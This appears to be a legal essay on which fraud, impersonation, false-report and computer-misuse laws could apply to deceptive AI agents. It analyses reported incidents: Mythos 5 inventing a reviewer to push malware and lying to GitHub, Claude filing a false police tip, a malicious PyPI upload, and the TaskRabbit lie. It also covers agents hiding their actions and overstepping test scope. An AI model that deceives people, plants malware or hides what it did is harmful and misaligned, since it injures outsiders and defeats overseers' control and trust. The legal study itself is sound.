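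The agent's goal poses a difficulty for this argument. According to AISI, the agent "took these actions to complete the task it had been set". The data it was looking for belonged to AISI, which wanted the agent to find it, and other people's computers were at most a means of reaching it. This would probably not defeat the charge, because a person who tricks a rental company out of a car to get to a wedding has still schemed to obtain the car. *Kelly* requires property to play more than a "bit part" in the scheme, and the attack couldn't have worked without running code on somebody's machine.

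The other difficulty is that the agent lied to the maintainer, while much of the property at risk belonged to the program's users. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the person deceived must also be the one who loses property. The argument from access is therefore plausible but far from certain to succeed. A prosecutor with this evidence would probably prefer the computer damage offence, which doesn't require that the defendant aimed to obtain property.

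The lies told to GitHub raise a smaller version of the same problem. Mythos 5 posed as a human to get a suspended account back. GitHub gives accounts away, and its decision to grant one resembles the decision to grant a licence in *Cleveland*. But an account can also come with computing time, and after *Kousisis* it would not help the defendant that GitHub lost no money by providing it.

*Kousisis* matters more to the TaskRabbit exchange of 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that, on the majority's reasoning, a babysitter who lies about her criminal record to get hired would be guilty of a federal crime even if she then looks after the children very well. The TaskRabbit worker was in much the same position as the babysitter's employer, except that he supplied labour and received the money. If his labour counts as property, paying him for it would not be a defence.

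Whether the lie was material would depend on which test a court adopted. It fits the looser test quite well, because the worker asked about robots and the model decided to hide the answer. It probably fails the stricter test, because the worker agreed to solve a puzzle and did only that. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the court should have left alone cases like this one, in which a person delivers exactly what they promised but lies about something else. A prosecution over one solved CAPTCHA would be absurd, but the safeguard against it is mostly prosecutors' good sense rather than the wording of the statute.

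### The Fraud Act 2006 and lies told to machines

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the closest offence is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. A person commits it by dishonestly making a false representation, intending by doing so to make a gain, cause someone else a loss, or expose someone else to a risk of loss. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. Nobody has to believe the representation, so the comment from "Lena Brandt" could be a completed offence from the moment the account posted it, even though Demir held firm and the maintainer refused the code.

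But section 5 limits "gain" and "loss" to money or other property. The property can be intangible and the loss can be temporary, but a maintainer's approval is hardly money or property. As in the United States, the better argument is that users might have had to pay to remove malicious code. A prosecutor need only prove an intention to expose them to that risk.

English law is less helpful to prosecutors when data is stolen. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained an exam paper in advance. The court held that he could not be guilty of stealing the confidential information in it because information is not property under the law of theft. The Fraud Act defines property similarly, so an English court may well reach the opposite result from *Carpenter*.

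Labour and services aren't property in this sense either. Section 11 of the Act separately covers obtaining services dishonestly, but only where the service is provided for payment and the defendant intends not to pay in full. Ordinary GitHub accounts are free, and the TaskRabbit worker was presumably paid, so neither case falls under section 11.

The Fraud Act also covers lies told to machines. Older deception offences required someone to deceive a human mind, which caused problems once people started dealing with automated systems. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to any system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". In the AISI case, the agent lied to AI systems as well as people. Its fake notice of approval to other AI agents and its false bug report, which hid instructions for AI coding tools,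 could both be representations under section 2(5), although the prosecutor would still have to connect them to property. The American wire fraud statute has no equivalent provision, so it is less clear whether a lie told only to software deceives anyone.

### Does the false identity have to belong to a real person?

American identity-theft law protects people whose names or numbers someone else uses. 18 U.S.C. § 1028(a)(7) makes it a crime to use "a means of identification of another person" without lawful authority, in connection with a violation of federal law or a state felony. A means of identification is a name or number that can identify a specific individual, alone or together with other information, so an invented name does not qualify. Other parts of § 1028 cover false identity documents, but the agents are not reported to have made any.

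Section 1028A, on aggravated identity theft, adds a mandatory two years in prison when a person uses someone else's identity during and in relation to certain felonies, including wire fraud and the more serious offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court has narrowed the section twice.

In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), a Mexican citizen gave his employer identity cards with his own name but with numbers that belonged to other people. The court held that the government had to prove he knew the numbers were somebody else's. So if a real German engineer named Lena Brandt came forward, the coincidence alone would not make the agent's comment identity theft, even if a human had written it.

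*Dubin v. United States* (2023) involved the manager of a psychology practice in Texas who had overbilled Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The claim contained a patient's real name and number, but the fraud was about the qualifications of the employee who had done the testing. The court held that the misuse of an identity must be "at the crux" of what makes the underlying conduct criminal, so the appearance of a real name in the paperwork isn't enough.

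18 U.S.C. § 912 makes it a crime to pretend to be an officer or employee of the United States and then either act as one or use the pretence to obtain money, a document or something else of value. The officer can be imaginary, because the statute protects the government's authority. Pennsylvania has a similar offence covering public servants, in section 4912 of its criminal code. None of the agents in these incidents claimed to hold public office. If one had told the maintainer that it worked for the US government's cybersecurity agency, using an invented name would not have been a defence.

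### The online impersonation laws of California, Texas and New York

Several states have laws against online impersonation. California's Penal Code § 528.5 makes it a misdemeanour to "credibly" impersonate "another actual person" online, knowingly and without that person's consent, to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation is credible if another person would reasonably believe it, or did. GitHub's headquarters are in San Francisco, so a California prosecutor might well take an interest in a case like AISI's. But the statute does not cover impersonating an invented engineer, because the person impersonated must be "actual".

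Texas, where Demir lives, has a harsher law. Under section 33.07 of its Penal Code, using "the name or persona of another person" without consent to create a web page or post messages is a felony, punishable by two to ten years in prison, if the user intends to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten anyone. The same chapter defines harm to include introducing a computer virus, so the harmful purpose of the fake endorsement would be fairly easy to prove. The prosecution would still fail because the persona has to belong to another person.

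The Texas felony also excludes messages sent through an email program or a "message board program". Reuters describes Demir as posting his warning on the project's "message board", which would probably help the defence. But a GitHub profile is a web page, and creating a web page in somebody else's name is a separate way of committing the felony. Texas has a lesser offence for emails that use another person's identifying information.

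New York's criminal impersonation law, Penal Law § 190.25, covers anyone who "impersonates another" with intent to obtain a benefit or to injure or defraud. A benefit can be any gain or advantage, so unlike wire fraud, the crime does not require a scheme to obtain money or property. In *People v. Golb* (2014), the state's highest court upheld several convictions of a man who had sent emails in the name of a scholar he wanted to discredit, and accepted that damage to reputation can be an injury. But New York courts have generally understood "another" to mean a real person.

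The New York law also covers pretending to represent "some person or organization". That could include the agent's false notice of approval, because a bot that announces a project's decisions arguably claims to speak for the project. However, nothing published connects the AISI case to New York.

England has no real equivalent of these statutes. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, but only if the sender intends it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. The "Lena Brandt" comment was an attempt to get code approved. It may have upset Demir, but that doesn't seem to have been its purpose.

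### If the agent had used a real maintainer's name

Suppose that, instead of inventing Lena Brandt, the agent finds a real engineer who maintains a well-known networking tool. It copies her name, photograph and biography into a new GitHub account and posts the same comment. The maintainer of myNetwork recognises her name and trusts the review a little more.

The wire fraud charge hardly changes. The lie may be more persuasive, but the prosecution still has to show that it was meant to obtain money or property. The state offences now fit well because the engineer is a real person who did not consent, her profile makes the impersonation credible, and the purpose is to get malware into a program. In Texas, creating the profile could be a felony even before the account posts anything.

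A federal identity theft charge also becomes possible. The engineer's name and biography identify a specific individual, and the impersonator chose her for who she was, which satisfies *Flores-Figueroa*. To add the mandatory two years, the prosecutor would also need to prove one of the listed felonies. An attempt to damage computers would count, but *Dubin* might still bar the added sentence because the hidden malware makes that attempt criminal and the engineer's name only helps to get the malware accepted. If the prosecutor could prove wire fraud instead, the false answer about who had reviewed the code would be much closer to the crux of the crime.

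In the hypothetical, these laws do little for the person who is lied to. A real name and an invented one might mislead the maintainer equally, and Demir would face the same false contradiction in either case. The additional crimes depend on the use of the engineer's real name, though the engineer may never hear about the exchange. An evaluator could avoid most of this liability by preventing its agents from using real people's names, but the agents would still deceive strangers.

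### A false witness in a real murder case

The Philadelphia tip fits a criminal statute better than any of the lies in the AISI test, although it did not use a false name. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty. Writing as an invented witness in a real murder case, the model said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a real street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

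In the Pennsylvania General Assembly's official text, section 4906(b)(2) applies to a person who "pretends to furnish such authorities with information relating to an offense" while knowing that they have none. The offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. The model's tip went to a police department and concerned a real homicide. The model claimed to have seen something, but it had no information about the homicide beyond what was on the page. LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania Senate Bill SB182* (2025) lists a proposal to amend section 4906, but the official text shows no amendment since 2008.

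Section 4906 doesn't require the police to believe a report, read it or spend any time on it, so it would not matter that the tip achieved nothing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the department said the tip never reached homicide investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that no person reviewed it, although it entered the department's tip records.

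In English law, by contrast, a person who falsely claims to have information for a police inquiry commits an offence under section 5(2) of the Criminal Law Act 1967 only if the claim causes "wasteful employment of the police". Philadelphia officers searched their records for the tip because Anthropic told them about it, so a court might not find that the tip itself wasted their time.

Anthropic said that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". This gives a defence lawyer only a weak argument that nobody was *pretending* to inform the police, because the model wrote in the first person and asked the police to get in touch. The explanation is more useful against a charge of unsworn falsification under section 4904, a more serious misdemeanour that involves making a written false statement with intent to mislead a public servant. Someone who fills in a form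 as an exercise may know that its contents are false but does not want a detective to act on them.

Section 4904 also contains a possible defense that section 4906 lacks. It borrows a rule from perjury law that protects people who retract a falsehood before it affects the proceeding and before it becomes obvious that the falsehood will be exposed. Anthropic told the police about the tip in early October, before anyone there had noticed it. However, it is debatable whether a murder inquiry is a "proceeding" under this rule, and whether Anthropic's nine-day wait after discovering the tip would matter.

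Other Pennsylvania offences fit less well:

- **Falsely incriminating another person, section 4906(a):** The informant must intend to implicate someone, and the tip pointed to nobody in particular.
- **Reporting an invented crime, section 4906(b)(1):** The homicide was real.
- **Giving police a false identity, section 4914:** An officer must first have told the person that they are under investigation.
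- **Tampering with public records, section 4911:** This covers a knowingly false entry in a record that the government receives or keeps. It is arguable because the tip went into the department's records, although the section seems better suited to doctored files than to messages from the public.

### Why the federal false-statements law probably does not apply

Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement about a matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government is punishable by up to five years in prison. A city police department is not federal, but courts have sometimes applied the law to false statements made to local bodies when a federal agency had power over the matter, for instance because the agency was funding it. Nothing published suggests that this homicide was a federal case.

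If it were, the tip would still have to be false and material. The tip began with the cautious phrase "I may have information", and a defence lawyer might cite *Thompson v. United States* (2025). According to the law firm Hilgers Graben (2025), the Supreme Court held in that case that a ban on false statements to certain regulators and lenders does not necessarily extend to misleading ones. That argument would not apply to the next sentence, in which the model claimed to recall a sighting. A false statement is generally material if it could have influenced the decision-maker, whether or not it did. A vague sighting reported by an anonymous person might just meet that test.

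Another of Anthropic's disclosures comes closer to federal jurisdiction because it involves visas. Novaknown, drawing on other press reports, says that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. An incomplete form is not necessarily false, and the published accounts do not establish that the applications described invented people. Even if the applications did, a prosecutor would still have to show that forms too incomplete to process could have influenced a decision. The agents may also have submitted some forms by accident. Anthropic said that in a related test, Claude had several times expected another confirmation page before the form went through.

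Oddly, this means that reporting a made-up sighting in a murder case is probably a minor state offence at most, while submitting a false visa form that nobody processed could in principle lead to a five-year federal sentence.

### The documented lies against the offences

The table treats each lie as if a human had told it for the agent's apparent purpose. "Arguable" means a prosecutor would have a serious argument, but no known ruling settles the question. "Invented developers" covers the "Lena Brandt" comment and the messages sent under other invented names.

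| Offence and element | Invented developers | False notice to other agents | Appeal to GitHub as a human | Philadelphia tip | TaskRabbit message | Hypothetical: real maintainer's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud: material lie | Met | Arguable | Met | Arguable | Arguable | Met |
| Wire fraud: aimed at money or property | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Missing | Arguable | Arguable |
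| Fraud Act, s. 2: false representation | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Fraud Act, s. 2: intended gain, loss or risk of loss in money or property | Arguable | Arguable | Missing | Missing | Missing | Arguable |
| Identity theft, §§ 1028(a)(7) and 1028A: real person's identity | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Met |
| Identity theft: required link to another crime | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Missing | Arguable | Arguable |
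| False personation, § 912: claim to be a federal officer | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| State online impersonation: real person | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Met |
| State online impersonation: harmful or fraudulent purpose | Met | Arguable | Arguable | Missing | Arguable | Met |
| Pennsylvania false report, § 4906(b)(2): made to police | Missing | Missing | Missing | Met | Missing | Missing |
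| Pennsylvania false report: pretended information about an offence | Missing | Missing | Missing | Met | Missing | Missing |
| Pennsylvania unsworn falsification, § 4904: written false statement | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Pennsylvania unsworn falsification: aimed at misleading a public servant | Missing | Missing | Missing | Arguable | Missing | Missing |
| Federal false statement, § 1001: materially false | Met | Arguable | Met | Arguable | Arguable | Met |
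| Federal false statement: federal matter | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

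## Whose intent counts when the agent chose to lie?

Every "Met" in that table assumes a human told the lie. In the AISI and Philadelphia cases, an AI agent told it and, on the published evidence, no human knew at the time. Only a legal person (a human or an organisation such as a company) can be guilty of a crime, and an AI model is not one. A prosecutor would therefore need a rule that connects the agent's lie to the state of mind of a human or a company.

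### Can a human commit a crime through an AI agent?

Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, a person can commit a crime through someone else who doesn't know what they are doing. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child had committed any crime. The American federal version is 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves.

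An AI agent can easily be an instrument of this kind. An evaluator who told an agent to invent a reviewer and get malware into a public project would be as guilty as if they had typed the messages. The law doesn't regard a model as responsible for its own choices, which undercuts the defence that the agent's choice to lie broke the chain of causation. A defendant might cite *R v Kennedy* (2007), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin did not cause the death of the adult who freely injected it. But that rule rests on the idea that informed adults are responsible for their own choices.

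The obstacle is the human's intent. In *Michael*, the poison reached the baby by a route the mother hadn't planned, but she wanted the result. AISI, by contrast, wanted its agent to find data on AISI's own simulated network. American courts also interpret "willfully" strictly. In *United States v. Curran* (1994), a businessman secretly reimbursed his employees for political donations, which led campaign treasurers to unknowingly file false reports with federal election authorities. A federal appeals court overturned his convictions, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the treasurers' reporting duties and meant to frustrate them.

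Pennsylvania has its own rule, which would apply to the false murder tip. It covers a person who, with the state of mind that the offence requires, causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do something criminal. The false-report offence requires knowing that one has no information to give, and nobody at Anthropic knew there was a tip.

### Wilful blindness and recklessness

Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) concerned a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The House of Lords took a similar view in *The Star Sea* (2001), a shipping insurance case, where Lord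 Scott said that the suspicion must be "targeted on specific facts".

AISI's staff would have had to believe it highly probable that an agent was deceiving outsiders, and then avoid finding out. A general belief that models sometimes misbehave isn't enough. AISI had no live monitor on the test, but failing to build one is different from switching one off. According to AISI, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the security alert, so it wasn't avoiding the facts.

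Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would extend the doctrine of wilful blindness. They argue that courts may infer guilt when a company could have tested how an opaque system behaves under stress but declined to. This seems to stretch *Global-Tech*, which distinguished wilful blindness from both recklessness and negligence. The argument also applies poorly to evaluators, whose job is to stress-test models.

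Recklessness is easier to prove because it requires only awareness of a risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords overturned their convictions because they had not realised that the fire might spread. Gervais and Nay see promise in recklessness because it moves attention from the lie to a human's decision to run the agent.

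A prosecutor would start with AISI's admission that it weighed a risk when it left the agent's internet access open. But AISI says it did not anticipate that the agent would use its access "to direct action at real people". If that is true, AISI knowingly accepted a different danger from the one that materialised, and a court would probably call that carelessness.

An evaluator who foresaw the danger would still be guilty of few of the offences discussed so far. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and the Fraud Act requires an intention about gain or loss, so recklessness isn't enough for either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Section 3 of the British Computer Misuse Act comes closest to covering the evaluator, because recklessness about the damage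 is enough, but the evaluator must still know that the act is unauthorized.

### When does a company have a guilty mind?

Under American federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909 in *New York Central*, a case about illegal rebates that a railroad paid to sugar shippers. The rule applies even if the employee is junior or broke company policy. But it still requires a guilty employee, and an AI agent doesn't count as one.

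*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) offers a possible way around this. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. At an AI evaluator, one person might know that the internet is open, another that the filters are off and a third that agents are persistent. Together, those facts show a risk, but none of the three people knew about the lie. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused, in a civil fraud case, to combine employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind for the company.

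However, the evaluator's own records may contain the lie. The false murder tip was in Anthropic's records for 72 days before anyone found it. No known case holds that a company knows what is in a log that none of its staff have read, and a court would probably be reluctant to hold this because companies keep so many logs.

In the English case *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that a supermarket chain was not liable for its store manager's failings because he wasn't part of its "directing mind". The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this rule for a list of economic crimes that includes fraud. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of them within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, so the head of a large testing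 division might well count. The 2023 list left out computer misuse, but the government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending the rule to every offence. A prosecutor would have to apply whichever version was in force when the test took place. Under either version the senior manager must personally be guilty, so neither makes the company guilty if no human knew about the lie.

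The same Act created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, which took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies to large organisations, defined as those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Such an organisation is guilty if an associated person, such as an employee or contractor, commits fraud to benefit it or its clients, even if no manager knew. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

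The new offence doesn't cover an AI agent's lies, because an associated person has to be a person. In law, an AI agent that lies hasn't committed fraud, so the company has no fraud to prevent. Parliament could fill this gap by treating an AI agent as an associate. In practice, the offence would then punish large companies for poor precautions. It would affect developers and private contractors more obviously than AISI, which belongs to a government department.

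### What did the agents believe?

An agent's beliefs alone cannot make anyone guilty. But a court that wanted to attribute the agent's state of mind to someone else would need to know what the agent believed. Published findings about agents' beliefs also limit what later evaluators can claim they didn't know.

AISI describes its evidence as a "mixed picture". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it apparently concluded that the two developers were part of the test. A person who sincerely thinks their targets have agreed to a security exercise isn't behaving dishonestly towards them, but that belief wouldn't excuse putting malware on GitHub's servers. When the other user exposed the code, the agent replaced it with a new malicious version and publicly claimed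 to have fixed an accidental mistake. This looks like guilt, though a participant in a realistic exercise would also hide what they had done.

Anthropic has examined the question more closely in four other incidents where Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

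The most worrying of the four cases involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. While trying to register, the model wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

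Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model in the original run had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding more signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, much as before. It reliably abandoned the planned upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

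The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The agents may therefore not have shared a single belief about what they were doing. Anthropic also tried to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity, but considers the results only weak evidence. Its assessment doesn't cover the AISI test.

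Anthropic calls the two problems it found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It uses recklessness to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. That describes how a model behaves, whereas legal recklessness depends on what a person realised. The boys in *R v G* carried on with something that could cause harm, but they were not legally reckless because they hadn't seen the danger. Biased reasoning resembles wilful blindness, but Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning.

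One result comes close to the legal meaning of recklessness. When researchers paused the run shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to the upload and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. But nobody had asked it that in the original run. Even if the model met the legal definition, that wouldn't make any human reckless. A prosecutor would find the assessment's evidence about Anthropic more useful. The company knew of these tendencies in detail by September, and it says its earlier safety documents had described milder forms.

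### Should the law treat the agent's conduct as intentional?

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes closing the gap by having courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI had taken reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that courts consider a person's state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to prove what the speaker understood, because otherwise people might be afraid to speak. This reason does not apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid.

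This works fairly well for defamation and copyright, the two areas Ayres and Balkin discuss in detail, where the loser usually pays money. It works much less well for crime. The defendant would be a human evaluator who could go to prison, and an offence that carries ten years because it requires intent would become an offence of carelessness. Evaluators might also respond as the court feared speakers would, by avoiding the tests most likely to reveal dangerous behaviour.

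Gervais and Nay would let courts decide case by case whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, based on five factors:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system's behaviour went beyond what a human had told it to do.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept going.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design predictably leads people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did.
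- **Deployment context:** whether it was operating somewhere risky or among vulnerable people.

AISI's agent would fit the first two factors well. Nobody suggested a fake reviewer to it, and it pursued its plan for much of a day and a half. In Gervais and Nay's experiment, an agent building a small web server faced missing files, blocked ports and similar faults in 50 trials and never switched to a different goal. The reliance factor fits less well, since Anthropic didn't design Mythos 5 to pose as a code reviewer. The opacity factor may or may not fit, because the agent left a long written record, but that record may not reflect why it acted.

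A high score would still not identify a guilty human. Gervais and Nay accept this, and say the same system might meet the threshold for intent in a civil claim but not in a criminal case. They warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage the credibility of criminal law, which they would keep as a "backstop". Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, note that the factors are not yet a recognised legal test, and that California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, applies only to civil cases.

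Others have been more willing to consider the agent itself as the wrongdoer. In Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), a group of scholars said they were not ready to reject holding artificial agents responsible, and compared them to corporations and dangerous animals. Gervais and Nay do reject it for crimes, because it makes little sense to blame a system that nobody can punish, deter or shame. That seems right, since Anthropic would be the one paying any fine on Mythos 5, and it would be more honest to ask whether Anthropic deserved it.

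*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) defines an AI's intentionality as a measurable pattern of behaviour, with features such as foresight and commitment over time, and argues that it depends on how developers build the system. That would make it easier to say that a developer chose to build a system that acts intentionally, but not that the developer chose the lie. For civil claims, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that searching for intent in the user's mind or inside the model is futile, and proposes relying on logs of what the human and the agent did. Criminal courts must still consider the user's state of mind, but logs could show them when an evaluator learned what the agent was doing.

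Legislatures could instead make it an offence to run an AI system in a way that creates an unjustifiable risk, as Gervais and Nay suggest. Prosecutors would then not need to prove that anyone intended the lie. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, already has an offence of recklessly endangering people, but it covers only danger of death or serious injury, so it would not apply to fake accounts on GitHub.

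### The same test in June and in December 2026

Suppose a private testing company in London runs a hacking exercise in June 2026 with a model much like Mythos 5. The team leader knows that the filters are off and that the agent has internet access. She has no live monitoring and doesn't expect to need it. The agent invents a reviewer and tries to get malware into a stranger's project. She finds out a week later.

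Some warnings had appeared by June. The GPT-4 safety document had described the TaskRabbit lie three years earlier. In February 2026, as Yao recounts, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after its proposed change was rejected. In May, Gervais and Nay described 100 simulated negotiations in which AI agents made up budget limits and other constraints. A careful team leader might have recognised the risk from these reports, and failing to do so might be negligent. But recklessness depends on what she actually realised, and if she thought of the open connection only as a way to download tools, she wasn't reckless. Her position would be stronger still if the connection had been open by mistake, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it was in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

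AISI ran its test from 25 to 28 July, between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's. OpenAI's disclosure, on 21 July, concerned models breaking out of an isolated environment, not lying to people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) did not appear until 30 July. On the question of deception, AISI was therefore much closer to the June position.

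Suppose the company repeats the test in December without changing anything. The team leader has read AISI's report and knows that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to uninvolved people in 60% of attempts in the follow-up simulations. She knows that AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. A jury would probably find that she saw the risk and had no good reason to take it. Telling the agent in the prompt to leave outsiders alone would help her only a little. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time three steps later.

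She would still probably not be guilty of fraud, because she doesn't want anyone deceived. English juries may infer intent when a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain. A prosecutor could argue that if the 60% rate held on the live internet, five separate runs would give a 99% chance of at least one attack. But the rate was much lower in AISI's live runs, and courts rarely treat this kind of statistical foresight as intent. For example, a builder isn't guilty of assault for starting work on a large bridge, even though he can be almost sure that somebody will get hurt.

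The best charge would be under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, which treats causing an act as doing it. Her recklessness about the damage would be enough for that part of the offence. The prosecutor would argue that she knew no outsider had consented, so she knew that anything the agent did to outsiders' systems would be unauthorized. She would reply that the only act she knew about was starting a test on her own company's machines. No court is known to have decided between these arguments. Hers is probably stronger, because it is hard to know that an act is unauthorized before it has happened or is certain to happen.

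She would lose that defence if she learned of the attack while it was still going on. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he did nothing once he knew about it. An evaluator who sees an agent planting malware through a fake account and lets the run continue to find out what it does next would be in much the same position.

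## Does the evaluator or the developer answer for what the agent said?

Civil courts sometimes make one party pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. A person deceived by an AI agent would want to use the same rule against the evaluator or the developer. Whether they can depends first on agency law, which courts developed for people acting on behalf of others.

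American courts usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential but non-binding summary of the law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes an official comment that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

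Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites only one article in support. Some scholars would already apply agency law to AI agents, because it has always dealt with agents who use their own judgment and sometimes disobey. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, so agency law stops being useful where an AI system is hardest to control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) would use agency law mainly as a list of problems for engineers to prevent.

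A court that follows the Restatement can treat the agent as a tool, which makes its output the user's own act. It can instead apply, by analogy, vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. The choice matters most for claims that require dishonesty. If the agent is a tool, AISI posted the "Lena Brandt" comment, but the court must still look for dishonesty among AISI's staff. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the employee's whole wrong, including the intent to deceive.

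### The agent as a tool

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the tool approach. The airline's chatbot had given Jake Moffatt wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare, and Air Canada denied liability. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

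Lawyers disagree about how much this decision matters. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it a milestone, but also an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), writing in an email discussion among law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The facts also differ, because Air Canada's chatbot answered customers' questions in the airline's name, while "Lena Brandt" wrote to strangers on somebody else's website, where AISI's name appeared nowhere. The decision would help an outsider rebut any claim by AISI that the agent was a separate being, but the outsider would still have to prove that AISI had been careless, as Moffatt did with Air Canada.

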